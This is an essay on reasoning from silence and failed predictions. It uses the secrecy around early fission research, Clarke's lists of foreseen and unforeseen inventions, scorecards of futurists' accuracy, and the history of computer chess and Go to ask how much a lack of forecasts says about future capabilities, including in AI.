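Anyone who doubted Newcomb in 1902 could look up how much an engine weighed, but in 1933 no physicist had measured the figure that would decide whether atomic energy was usable. By 1941 physicists had measured it, along with others that mattered for a bomb, and many of them had stopped publishing. A reader of the British or American journals would have found no reports of fresh progress towards a nuclear weapon in either year. That silence was almost no evidence either way in 1933, but in 1941 it was a reason to think that somebody was working on a bomb.

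### A novel, a warning and an idea

H. G. Wells wrote about atomic bombs in his novel *The World Set Free* (1914), which the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read in Berlin in 1932. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) recalled that in the novel scientists discover artificial radioactivity in 1933, and a world war in 1956 destroys the major cities. Wells was right about the date of the discovery to within about a year. The book made a great impression on Szilard, but he regarded it as fiction and did not wonder whether such things could happen. That was reasonable, since novelists imagine many inventions that are never made.

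On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke in Leicester on transmutation, the changing of one element into another. Nature's report of the session, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), includes his warning that looking for a source of power in this work was "the merest moonshine". Other speakers described how they split nuclei. John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, for example, fired protons with energies of up to 700 kilovolts at lithium and boron. Each split required a hit from another machine-accelerated particle, so the process could not sustain itself.

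Sources differ on how much Rutherford denied. According to Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1*, he limited his claim to "the means at present at our disposal" and to present knowledge, and Niels Bohr and Albert Einstein were among those who agreed with him. Szilard's editors reprint a stronger version, in which Rutherford believed people were "not likely ever" to control atomic energy well enough to make it profitable. The limited claim was correct, because nuclear energy needed a new discovery, which came five years later. Newcomb had wrongly said that flight needed one too.

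Szilard, by then a refugee in London, read about the speech in a newspaper. He was thinking about it on a walk when, crossing Southampton Row, he realized that the process might sustain itself if a neutron split a nucleus that then released two more neutrons.

### What was missing in 1933

A chain reaction depends on how many neutrons each split nucleus passes on. Suppose that each fission, as physicists later called the splitting of a heavy nucleus, releases ν neutrons on average, and that a fraction p of them go on to split other nuclei. Each fission then causes k more:

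k = ν × p

If the reaction starts with N fissions, the nth generation after that has N × kⁿ. With k at 0.9, a thousand fissions fall to about five after fifty generations. With k at 1.1, they grow to about 117,000. With k at 2, a single fission leads to about 10²⁴ in the eightieth generation, roughly half the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium. A reactor holds k at 1, and a bomb needs it well above 1.

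The fraction p is always below 1, because some neutrons escape through the surface and others are absorbed by nuclei that do not split. A larger lump loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface, because surface area grows more slowly than volume. Newcomb used the same geometry to argue against large aeroplanes. k cannot reach 1 unless the lump has at least a certain mass, called the critical mass.

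If ν, the average number of neutrons each reaction releases, is 1 or less, no lump of material is large enough to sustain a chain reaction. In 1933, nobody knew whether any element would release more than one neutron when hit by one. Szilard had worked out the general laws, including critical mass, and applied for a patent in the spring of 1934, but he did not know which element to use. He first considered beryllium, which looked unstable only because a published mass for helium was wrong. He wanted to hire somebody to test all ninety-two elements, but could not interest other physicists in the idea.

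Szilard's patent application mentioned uranium and thorium as unstable elements, but hardly anyone could read it. He feared what the idea might lead to, so he assigned the patent to the British Admiralty, which kept it secret from 1936. It was not published until 1949.

Weart (1976) writes in *Scientists with a secret* that Szilard had not yet got to uranium when others did. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that neutrons split uranium, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained the result as fission. On 21 December, before he heard of this, Szilard wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw his patent because he could not make the process work. Like Wilbur Wright in 1901, Szilard had thought harder about the problem than anyone else and gave up on it shortly before the answer came.

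### Fermi's ten per cent

Szilard heard the news in January 1939 and wanted physicists to keep quiet about chain reactions. He most needed to persuade Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. The physicist Isidor Rabi passed the message on, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, recounts that Rabi asked what he meant, and Fermi said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility. When Rabi asked what "remote" meant, Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi objected that ten per cent is not remote when people may die of it.

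The story comes from Szilard, who told it about twenty years later, so the exact figure deserves some caution. If it is right, Fermi put the chance at 10%, and only because Rabi pressed him for a number. A forecast of 50% would have been five times higher, and that counts against Fermi's judgment. But he doubted the outcome because he thought a splitting nucleus was unlikely to release enough neutrons, and he was already doing experiments to find out.

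Within weeks, by mid-March, two teams at Columbia and one in Paris had each shown that fission releases neutrons. Counting them was harder. The Columbia physicists estimated about two per fission, so at least half would have to cause another fission, and a chain reaction looked barely possible. The Paris group estimated between three and four, so a quarter to a third would be enough. The true value is about 2.5, which requires about 40%. On 2 December 1942, at the University of Chicago, Fermi and a team that included Anderson achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction.

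### How physicists stopped publishing

For most of 1939, scientists discussed nuclear energy openly, so there was no silence to draw conclusions from. Szilard and his friends tried that spring to keep the research secret. They asked the Physical Review, the main American journal, to delay the Columbia papers, and British physicists promised to help. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused. Its members did not believe every laboratory would keep such a pact, and feared they would have trouble raising money if others published first. They had also read a mistaken press release that made it seem an American group had already announced their discovery. In April they published their neutron count, and scientists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments. *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of how Americans reacted to the discovery of fission, describes it as common knowledge that a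 hugely destructive bomb had come closer.

When war broke out in September, scientists in France, Germany and Britain began to hold back their work on fission. Americans mostly went on publishing until the following summer, but they had already withheld a few papers. Szilard held back his calculations for a reactor. Fermi and Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable as a moderator, the material in a reactor that slows neutrons down so that they split uranium more easily. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but his department's senior physicist, George Pegram, eventually asked him to keep the figure secret. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption wrongly, gave up on carbon, and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen of which they never had enough. Weart thinks that Fermi's figure might have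 led them to take a different approach.

In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton wrote a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element, now called plutonium, that would also undergo fission. Szilard persuaded him to hold the paper back. On 15 June the Physical Review printed a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who had observed the first step of Turner's process without recognizing its connection to fission. Physicists from as far away as Britain protested the letter's publication.

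Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin used the alarm to set up a censorship committee. Journal editors sent it their papers on fission, and it decided which ones to hold back. Weart dates Breit's first move to about the beginning of June, while *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of the bomb project, dates his proposal for the committee to April. Physicists ran the scheme themselves. The government committee on uranium was almost inactive, and an admiral who attended one of its meetings had suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary.

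### Flyorov and the missing papers

In 1940 Georgy Flyorov (or Flerov), a young Soviet physicist, discovered with Konstantin Petrzhak that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. He joined the armed forces after the German invasion. According to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he tried to follow uranium research in his spare moments and noticed that foreign journals had stopped publishing the articles on it that had appeared regularly before the war. He concluded that other countries had made the work secret because they were building a bomb.

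Flyorov wrote several letters urging his country to resume its own research, though people often mention only one, to Stalin. The encyclopedia entry dates the letters to 1941–1942 and names the physicist Igor Kurchatov and the science official Sergei Kaftanov among the recipients. The Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov* dates a letter to Kurchatov to 1942. It contained pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb, and Flyorov wrote to Stalin after getting no reply. It is unclear whether Stalin saw that letter. Dyakov and Gurevich (2013), in *Участие в атомном проекте СССР*, a history of Soviet atomic work at the Ioffe Institute, confirm that open papers on uranium vanished from the middle of 1940 and that one of the letters reached Kaftanov. They also say that nobody has established what became of the originals of his letters to the government. The evidence is good enough to date his appeal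 to Stalin to 1942, but not to an exact day.

The drop from many papers to none was stronger evidence of a bomb project than a mere lack of papers would have been, because it needed an explanation. But there were other possible explanations. American physicists had withheld uranium papers as a precaution before their government was doing much about a bomb, so anyone who drew Flyorov's conclusion about America in the summer of 1940 would have been premature. A wartime item in TIME reports "voluntary censorship" of all American scientific publications, which could have removed papers on uranium whether or not anybody was building a weapon.

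As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the papers had a 90% chance of vanishing if there was a bomb project and a 30% chance if there was not. The likelihood ratio is then 3, which raises a 20% probability of a project to 43%. If the papers had only a 10% chance of vanishing without a project, the ratio is 9 and the probability rises to 69%. In either case, Flyorov had good reason to ask for an investigation, but not to be certain.

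The strength of the evidence depends on how many journals Flerov had seen. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* describes fresh foreign magazines reaching him by a quirk of fate, which suggests a handful of issues rather than a full run. A few issues without an article on uranium would be much weaker evidence of secrecy than two years without one. People have also taken the lack of any American response to his and Petrzhak's discovery as a sign of secrecy. Ptak, a bookseller who writes about the history of science, points out that the pact between Hitler and Stalin gave Americans another reason not to reply.

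The missing papers were better evidence that people were working on a bomb than that they would succeed. German scientists had also gone quiet about fission, yet a Soviet mission to Germany in 1945, which included Flyorov, found that the German project had not got very far.

The Soviet government did not have to rely on his reasoning, because by October 1941 its spies had obtained a report by the MAUD Committee, the British body that studied whether a bomb was possible. According to the Wilson Center, Stalin started a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943, prompted by intelligence and by his own scientists.

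### The same four questions, before and after

| | Before December 1938 | After the middle of 1940 |
|---|---|---|
| Was anyone in a position to know? | No. Nobody knew of an element that would work. | Yes, in several American and British laboratories. |
| Did they look? | Szilard did, with little money or support. | Yes, and the war made it urgent. |
| Would they have said so? | Most would have, though Szilard kept his patent secret. | No. They had agreed not to. |
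| Would outsiders have heard? | Yes, through the journals. | Only from spies, or by noticing what was missing. |

In the earlier period, silence was weak evidence because probably nobody was in a position to see nuclear energy coming. Suppose the chance that anybody was in that position was 5%, and each of the other three links held with a probability of 0.9. The chance of a known prediction is then below 4%, so silence could lower a 20% probability of nuclear energy only to a little over 19%. A physicist in 1935 who noted that no serious colleague expected atomic power had learned almost nothing about whether it would arrive in the 1940s. The first readable signs came with the discovery of fission, four years before the first reactor.

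After 1940 the third link broke, and people who knew a good deal said nothing. They kept quiet because they thought a bomb might work. That made silence more likely if a bomb was coming, so the silence was evidence for one. If they had kept quiet for some unrelated reason, their silence would again have been almost worthless as evidence.

Only somebody who knew that the physicists had a reason for secrecy could read the silence that way. A newspaper reader in 1942 who thought "if there were an atomic bomb project, I would have heard" was relying on people who had decided not to tell him. He might not have learned otherwise until after the war. APS News (2024) describes a 1946 request to publish research that physicists had withheld during the war.

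### AI companies that know more than they release

AI developers can also know about a capability before outsiders can test it. Suppose a company has a model that proves theorems no released model can prove, and says nothing about it for some months. Mathematicians who can use only released models cannot test it, so if none of them predicts such proofs, that is weak evidence that the proofs are far off.

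The resemblance to 1940 is limited. Fermi kept his carbon figure secret because it might help Germany. But a company can win customers, investors and staff by announcing what its models can do, so when it says nothing about a capability, the most likely reason is often that they lack it. That reasoning is weaker for a capability that would be dangerous to advertise, such as a new way of breaking into computers. Even then, an outsider arguing as Flyorov did would need to show that the company used to publish regularly on the subject and had stopped, and to rule out more ordinary explanations, such as a wish to keep profitable methods from competitors.

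## What futurists foresaw and what they missed

Newcomb overlooked facts that were already available, while Rutherford lacked one that nobody had yet discovered. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke used this difference to classify mistaken predictions in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), a book about what technology might ultimately achieve. He also listed inventions people had long expected and inventions that, as far as he knew, nobody had. The second list seems to support the argument from surprise, since everything on it arrived without being predicted. How strongly it supports the argument depends on how Clarke chose the entries and on the results when people score predictions systematically instead of picking examples.

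### Failures of nerve and failures of imagination

*Quotes* (Arsov, 2025) reproduces long extracts from the book. Clarke calls a mistake a failure of nerve when the forecaster has all the relevant facts but cannot see that they lead to an inescapable conclusion. He puts Newcomb in this class, along with A. W. Bickerton, a professor who argued in 1926 that nobody could shoot anything to the Moon. Bickerton reasoned that an object needs a speed of seven miles a second to escape the Earth. A gram moving that fast has 15,180 calories of energy, but a gram of nitroglycerine, the most violent explosive, releases fewer than 1,500. He concluded that the explosive could not lift even itself.

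Bickerton's arithmetic is correct, but kerosene burning in liquid oxygen releases more energy for its weight than nitroglycerine does, as rocket pioneers had pointed out years before. The fuel also does not have to leave the Earth. It can burn at fairly low altitude and pass its energy to a small payload, so his figures showed only that each pound of payload needs at least ten pounds of explosive. A Soviet rocket carried half a ton to the Moon 33 years later.

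One of Clarke's cases involves the argument from surprise. In 1935 P. E. Cleator, founder of the British Interplanetary Society, published a book on rockets in which he asked readers to remember that people had once thought aeroplanes impossible. The astronomer Richard Woolley, reviewing the book in Nature in 1936, replied that such an analogy might mislead and dismissed space travel as "essentially impracticable". Woolley was right that the success of aeroplanes proved nothing about rockets, but he was wrong to dismiss space travel. He repeated the mistake in 1956, the year before the first satellite, when he told the press that space travel was "utter bilge".

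In Clarke's other class, failures of imagination, forecasters reason correctly from the known facts but do not allow for an important fact that is still undiscovered. He put Rutherford in this class. The philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in 1835 that people could never learn the chemistry of the heavenly bodies, but the spectroscope, an instrument that separates light into its colours, later allowed astronomers to do so.

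Clarke's distinction between failures of nerve and failures of imagination applies to silence as well as denial. In a failure of nerve, somebody was in a position to know and had usually published, so a reader could check the denial. In a failure of imagination, nobody was in that position, so neither silence nor denial is much evidence. Unfortunately, failures of imagination are hard to recognise in advance. A reader in 1835 might have found nothing wrong with Comte's reasoning, even though it was missing a fact. A reader today may also find nothing wrong with the case against telepathy, which may not be missing any facts.

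Clarke's First Law holds that when a distinguished but elderly scientist calls something impossible, he is "very probably wrong". Clarke based it on past claims of impossibility that had proved false. Yet his own list of expected inventions includes telepathy and communication with the dead, and the scientists who called those impossible have so far not been proved wrong.

### The expected and the unexpected

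Clarke made two lists of sixteen lines each, one of the unexpected and one of the expected. The unexpected list includes X-rays, nuclear energy, radio and television, photography, sound recording, transistors, lasers and carbon dating. He wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had foreseen any of them very far in advance. The expected list contains ideas that people had entertained for hundreds or thousands of years. It includes automobiles, flying machines, submarines and telephones, but also immortality, invisibility and teleportation.

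The technology writer Kevin Kelly returned to Clarke's lists almost fifty years later in The Technium's *Expected and Unexpected Inventions*. Kelly thought Clarke had in effect asked whether each invention would baffle a brilliant inventor of the past, such as Leonardo da Vinci or Benjamin Franklin. As far as he knew, Clarke had not searched old books for the first mention of each one. Leonardo would understand a helicopter, and he would also grasp the idea of teleportation, although nobody knows how to do it. Kelly used the same test to make his own list. He put genetically modified crops among the expected inventions, because they are a kind of breeding, and DNA fingerprinting among the unexpected. He concluded that an invention seems expected when people can picture it by analogy with something familiar.

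This test measures whether people would have understood how a machine works, not whether they predicted what it would do. Leonardo could not have understood a cathode ray, but he could easily have wished to see distant events, and other people wrote about doing so before television existed. The spreadsheet of science fiction inventions that accompanies Not Boring's *Sci-Fi Idea Bank* (2023) starts in the seventeenth century. Its early entries include Albert Robida's "telephonoscope" of 1883, which transmitted pictures and sound over long distances, and a similar device in a Jules Verne story of 1889. In Robert Cromie's novel *The Crack of Doom* (1895), people split the atom to create a destructive force. If fiction counts as prediction, at least two entries in Clarke's unexpected column belong in his expected column.

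Clarke should have suspected this, since he wrote in the introduction to the same book that few things could happen that nobody had already described in a book or magazine. He also knew that a person can predict only part of an invention. In a 1999 foreword, he said that in 1962 he would have believed in a book-sized object that held a whole library, but would have denied that any imaginable technology could instantly find any word in it.

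### The cell that nobody can count

The lists become more useful when arranged by two questions: whether anybody predicted the thing, and whether it arrived.

| | Arrived | Did not arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted | Automobiles, flying machines, steam engines, submarines, spaceships, telephones, transmutation of elements | Immortality, invisibility, levitation, teleportation, telepathy, communication with the dead |
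| Not predicted, according to Clarke | X-rays, photography, sound recording, transistors, lasers, carbon dating | No entries |

Clarke left the last cell empty because he had no reason to fill it. He also could not have filled it, since it contains everything that nobody thought of and that never came about. Anyone can keep inventing entries, such as a machine that peels oranges by sound, and the number of entries would depend on how finely they divided the possibilities.

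Without that cell, nobody can work out how often unpredicted things arrive. Sixteen lines of Clarke's lists are things that arrived unpredicted. If n more were unpredicted and never came, the share that arrived is

16/(16 + n)

Half of all unpredicted things arrive if n is 16, but only 1% do if n is 1,600. The true share is almost certainly small, but the starting probability should account for that, and it does not make the lack of a prediction strong evidence against a capability.

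The likelihood ratio depends much less on the missing number, n. By a generous count, seven of Clarke's expected inventions, all in the table's first cell, had arrived by 1962, and nine had not. Of the 23 things that had arrived, 16 (70%) were unpredicted. Among things that never came, the unpredicted share is n/(n + 9), which is very close to 100% when n is large. The likelihood ratio for having gone unpredicted is therefore about 0.70, whether n is ten thousand or ten million. It would lower a 20% probability to about 15%.

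So the ratio can be estimated from arrivals alone only if they are a fair sample, and Clarke's are not. He picked striking examples and made both columns the same length. Counting television and nuclear energy as predicted would lower the unpredicted share of arrivals from 70% to 61%. Listing radio and television separately would also change it. Some of his entries, such as relativity and the belts of radiation around the Earth, are not inventions. Statisticians can estimate how many kinds of thing a random sample has missed, but those methods don't work on a list of hand-picked examples.

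### Scoring the science-fiction writers

A fairer approach is to check all of a person's predictions and count how many came true. In 2022 the research firm Arb Research did this for Clarke, Isaac Asimov and Robert Heinlein, often called the "Big Three" of mid-twentieth-century science fiction. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, commissioned the work to learn whether people who think about the distant future are any good at predicting it. He chose these three because they were famous for entertaining stories rather than for being right, which reduces one selection effect.

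The researchers collected 475 files, covering about a third of the three men's non-fiction and none of their fiction. They found hundreds of predictions by reading and by searching for typical phrasing, and paid contractors to help score them. An unambiguous success got 2 points, a near miss or unclear case 1, and a clear failure 0. Each prediction also got a difficulty rating from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no existing trend behind it).

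Karnofsky looked mainly at predictions for thirty or more years ahead. Asimov got about half of his right, including some that Karnofsky thought far from obvious. Clarke was right about as often, but his successes were less impressive, and Heinlein got closer to 35%. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, summed up the three as not great but not terrible. Karnofsky called the record "fine", meaning that it gave no reason to dismiss all long-range forecasting.

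He admitted that he had no benchmark for a good score. Getting half the predictions right could be impressive or poor, depending on how hard they were. Heinlein, for example, got credit for saying that there would be no time travel. He also predicted both that people would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold and that they would have conquered it, so one of the two had to be right. The researchers didn't record how sure each writer was either, so the scores can't be used to judge calibration, which is how closely people's confidence matches how often they are right.

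The scores also depend on judgment. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer later tried to repeat part of the work with language models, using a newspaper article by Asimov. Arb had found 14 predictions in it. One model found from 6 to 17 on different runs, and a steadier one found between 12 and 17. In a typical run, ten of Arb's predictions matched the model's, and seven of those got the same score. The model's list lacked the other four, two of them probably because it had merged them with others about space. When people disagree about how many predictions a text contains, they use different totals to calculate the percentage that came true.

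### Kurzweil at 86% and at 7%

Dan Luu, who writes about software and engineering, judged a different group much more harshly. He took Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and scored those whose predictions were specific enough and old enough to judge. The inventor Ray Kurzweil scored 7% for accuracy, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business futurist Patrick Dixon 10%. Others, such as Alvin Toffler, were mostly too vague to score.

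Kurzweil's 7% is far below the 86% accuracy that people often claim for him. An article by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis listed 115 of Kurzweil's 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as essentially correct. Luu got 7% by scoring the list that the article cited. He thinks Kurzweil went wrong by expecting exponential growth almost everywhere and choosing figures that fitted it. In 2001, Kurzweil wrote that people were adding almost half a year to human life expectancy every year and would be adding more than a year within ten years. According to Luu, the actual gain was about 0.3 years per year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, and the rate had been roughly steady or falling since 1950.

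Luu also criticised Karnofsky, who had called Kurzweil's record somewhere between mediocre and fine. Karnofsky had relied on volunteers who rated 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false), and he counted "weakly true" together with "true". Luu objected that a prediction that is only weakly true is false as written. When he averaged the ratings for each prediction, only three of the 105 came out as true and 32 as plainly false.

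One reader answered him by recounting the ratings without the volunteers who had skipped many questions, and found that the number of true predictions depended on how the ratings were combined. Three predictions had an average rating below 1.5, six had a median of 1, and fourteen had 1 as their most common rating. The reader argued that, with averages, a few dissenters could keep a prediction from counting as true, and that raters sometimes disagreed because Kurzweil had been vague. The same reader objected to treating all failures alike, because an unlikely event predicted for 2010 that happens in 2011 is a different sort of miss from one predicted for 1965 that still has not happened. Another reader noted that Luu criticised futurists for being too certain but refused to score predictions that something "may" happen.

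The objection about near misses is fair if the question is whether a capability will ever arrive, but less fair if the question is when, because Kurzweil dated his claims. On the strict question, his record is poor even after considering the replies. Even the reader's most generous count is 14 correct out of 105, or 13%.

Luu also found better forecasters, but he chose them from memory after everyone he scored from the Wikipedia list had done badly, so they aren't evidence of how common good forecasters are. The programmer Steve Yegge got 50%. The economist Bryan Caplan got 100%, mostly by taking the cautious side against other people's rash bets, and a person can raise a score by choosing easier questions like these. Luu thought that the people who did well knew their subjects deeply and learned from their mistakes. Those who did badly tended to apply one big idea to everything.

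Arb's and Luu's figures conflict less than they appear to, because Arb and Luu scored different people and defined success differently. Both also scored only the top row of the table, measuring how many predictions came true. That helps readers decide how much to believe the next prediction. How much a lack of predictions should count against a capability depends instead on the share of actual developments that somebody had predicted. Neither scoring provides that share, since Asimov could have been right about everything he mentioned and still have missed most of what was coming.

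### Right about what, wrong about when

*Futurism's Track Record* gives Luke Muehlhauser's impressions from tracking down many old technology predictions and reading histories of invention. He believes informed opinion almost always greatly underestimates what will become technically feasible. Futurists judge feasibility much better, as long as their predictions don't violate known physics, but they often expect things too early. They are no better than anyone else at predicting which products will sell or how a technology will change society.

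The English mathematician Charles Babbage was right that an automatic computer was possible, but he was far too early. According to Clarke's original chapter, reprinted in *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017), Babbage had worked out the principles by 1819 but could not build the machine because nobody could make the gears precisely enough. Some twelve years after his death, his biographer wrote that it would doubtless always remain a theoretical possibility. Engineers built fast electronic computers in the 1940s.

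Clarke was too optimistic about some advances and too cautious about others. According to Open Culture's *Arthur C. Clarke Predicts in 2001 What the World Will Look By* (2015), he predicted household quantum generators by 2010, and in a 1964 documentary he predicted the internet, 3D printers and trained monkey servants. But in a novel he wrote in 1947, he put people in orbit in 1970 and on the Moon in 1978, and both happened nine years sooner. He recalled that most people had thought his dates wildly optimistic, so their expectations were even further off than his.

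Muehlhauser offered these as impressions and wished somebody would pay for a proper survey. They may suffer from a selection effect, since histories of invention are mostly about inventions that worked. For ideas that nobody has yet shown to be possible or impossible, he looked at whether informed opinion was moving towards the futurists' view. His example was machines with general intelligence, which more intellectuals thought feasible in 1980 than in 1955. Growing acceptance is some evidence that an idea is possible, but relying on it makes the futurists look right before anyone knows whether they are.

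If he is right on both counts, informed people's doubts should do little to lower the probability that a capability will ever arrive, and a futurist's early date should do little to raise the probability that it will arrive this decade.

### Did science-fiction writers predict everything?

In a discussion of Muehlhauser's article, one reader complained that futurists had entirely missed home computers, the web and antibiotics. Another replied that Murray Leinster had described networked home computers and something like a search engine in his 1946 story "A Logic Named Joe". On this view, technologies that seemed unforeseen had almost always appeared in a story, and they surprised only people who hadn't read it.

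Not Boring collected 3,567 ideas from science fiction and counted about 936 of them, or 26%, as built. Its compiler had chatbots fill in most of the spreadsheet and warned that it contained mistakes, some of which are easy to find. An "ether ship" from 1886 is marked as never built, but a "space-ship" from 1894 is marked as built. The submarine in Verne's *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Sea* is marked as fictional. The spreadsheet also generously credits a machine for composing sentences in *Gulliver's Travels* (1726) with anticipating the search engine of 1998.

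The more ideas there are, the less it means that one of them fits. Suppose that each of 3,567 independent ideas has a one in a thousand chance of resembling a given capability if the capability is not coming, and a two in a thousand chance if it is. A single writer's match then has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises a 20% probability to 33%. But the chance that at least one idea in the whole collection matches is

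1 − 0.999³⁵⁶⁷, or about 97%, if the capability is not coming

1 − 0.998³⁵⁶⁷, or about 99.9%, if it is coming

The likelihood ratio for finding a match somewhere is only about 1.03, which raises a 20% probability to 20.4%. These chances are invented, but the effect does not depend much on them. A reader who searches thousands of stories and finds one that fits has learned almost nothing, even if the writers had real insight.

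On the same assumptions, finding no match would be strong evidence against a capability, with a ratio of about 0.03. That figure overstates the evidence because writers reuse each other's ideas. For example, the spreadsheet has three time machines from before 1896. X-rays were also discovered even though, as far as Clarke knew, nobody had ever imagined anything like them.

Writers can also describe a machine in a story without predicting it, and most did not claim that their devices would exist. Clarke thought reading science fiction was essential for anyone looking more than ten years ahead, but he did not think more than 1% of its readers would be reliable prophets. A story has more weight as a forecast when the writer had a reason that others could check. According to a University of Warwick page, much of the genre's apparent foresight came from writers who used known physics to extend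 trends already under way, as with rockets and wireless communication. Cromie had no such reason in 1895, because nobody had yet discovered radioactivity.

Clarke had reasons for the communications satellite when he proposed it in nonfiction in 1945. Readers at the time could have checked his proposal against what engineers knew about rockets and radio, but they had no such way to tell "A Logic Named Joe", published the following year, from the other stories in the magazines. Clarke didn't try to patent the satellite, and he later said he would at least have tried if he had dreamed that the first experimental ones would be working while he was still in his forties.

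## Chess, Go and driverless cars: capabilities predicted too early or too late

Some of the first AI researchers were right that a machine could master chess but, like Babbage with his computer, expected it far too soon. Car companies later made the same mistake about driverless cars. Specialists thought a machine champion at the board game Go was much further off than it was.

### A chess champion within ten years

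In 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, told a meeting of operations researchers that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, "unless the rules bar it from competition". Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints part of the talk, which Simon and his colleague Allen Newell published the next year. Simon pointed out that one computer already played a fair game of checkers, others could play rudimentary chess, another composed music, and research was moving fast. He also predicted that within ten years a computer would prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about such programs.

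The mathematician Richard Bellman objected at once. Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount that he called it irresponsible to speak of machines that "think" and "create" without defining the words. His complaint was about vocabulary and gave no reason to doubt the predicted date.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus gave such a reason in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that strong players first notice that some part of the board matters, then calculate only there. Programs of the time had nothing like that first step, and they could not check every continuation because the number grows too fast. Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw had written a chess program to imitate how grandmasters play. According to Dr. Dobb's, it took more than an hour per move, and Dreyfus reported that a ten-year-old beginner had beaten it in 1960.

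Muehlhauser (2016) found that when Dreyfus wrote about what a "digital computer" could not do, he meant one programmed with the methods of the day. Muehlhauser judged the critique largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. People often remember Dreyfus instead as saying that no computer could ever play good chess, and they enjoy the fact that a program called Mac Hack beat him in 1967. Simon's ten-year deadline for a computer to become world chess champion passed a few months after that game, and no program was then close to doing so.

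### How Deep Blue won

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½ in May 1997. Simon's ten years had taken almost forty.

Deep Blue won mainly by counting out moves, at about 200 million positions a second. In three minutes that comes to 36 billion positions. A chess player has about 35 legal moves at each turn, so looking d turns ahead means examining about

35^d positions

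and 36 billion positions are enough for nearly 7 turns. A technique called alpha-beta search lets the program drop a line of play once it has found a better alternative. At best it cuts the number of positions to roughly the square root, which doubles the depth to almost 14. Deep Blue usually got to about 12, and went further when the moves were forced. Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* lists Simon and Newell among several independent inventors of alpha-beta, so they did supply part of the winning method. But they had expected progress to come from imitating grandmasters. Grandmasters helped IBM tune how the machine scored positions, but its search was nothing like theirs.

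Dreyfus was right that people don't play chess by counting out moves, but if he thought a machine would have to play as people do, he was wrong. Both he and Simon had expected progress in computer chess to depend on understanding human thought, but it depended far more on hardware. With perfect pruning, searching one turn deeper takes about √35, or 6, times as much computing. If computers double in speed every two years, adding one turn takes about five years, and going from 2 turns to 12 takes about fifty. IBM shortened the wait by building special chips. Anyone who had known in 1957 that search depth would be decisive could have worked out that ten years was much too short, but nobody could have been sure then that it would be.

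Deep Blue's victory at chess did not bring general intelligence because researchers had only assumed that the two were linked. Muehlhauser quotes a history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, in which the first AI researchers believed that the essence of great chess was the core of human intellect. Feigenbaum and McCorduck remark that somebody should have noticed all the brilliant chess players who are otherwise unexceptional. A win would have been strong evidence of general intelligence only if a machine without it would almost certainly lose, and Deep Blue won without it. Its chips generated chess moves and scored positions, and IBM would have had to rebuild much of the machine for it to play checkers.

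### Go came early

Deep Blue's method did not carry over to Go, in which players place stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines. A player has about 250 legal moves each turn, so a search of 36 billion positions reaches only four or five turns ahead, or about nine with perfect pruning. Nobody could write a good formula for scoring an unfinished position, either. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut, a Go enthusiast, told the New York Times that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at the game.

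Rémi Coulom was much better placed to judge. He had written Crazy Stone, one of the strongest Go programs, and had helped invent the technique they all used. The program plays out many games partly at random and concentrates on the moves that win most often. In March 2014 Crazy Stone beat a top professional who had given it a four-stone head start. When Wired asked Coulom that spring how long it would take a program to win without a head start, he said maybe ten years, but added that he did not like to make predictions.

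Coulom had predicted ten years for Go, but it took less than two. AlphaGo, a program by the AI company DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016. DeepMind's paper in Nature described a win over a professional as something people had thought was at least a decade away. Simon had made the opposite error with chess, predicting ten years for something that took forty.

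Coulom had a fair reason for his figure, since recent progress had been almost flat. Programs beat a leading professional with a four-stone handicap in 2012 and still needed four stones two years later. The first public sign that this would change came in December 2014, seven months after the Wired article, when Chris Maddison and colleagues, several of them at DeepMind, described a neural network that correctly predicted an expert's next move 55% of the time. Without looking ahead, it played about as well as a strong program that simulated a million positions per move. For the coverage condition, this means that outsiders had about ten months to notice the signs before the Fan Hui match. Coulom expressed his doubt before that period began, which was too early for it to be strong evidence.

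Lee Sedol had far better evidence and still misjudged the match. He had seen AlphaGo's games against Fan Hui and predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1. His prediction was probably right for the version that played those games, but AlphaGo had improved for five months by the time he faced it.

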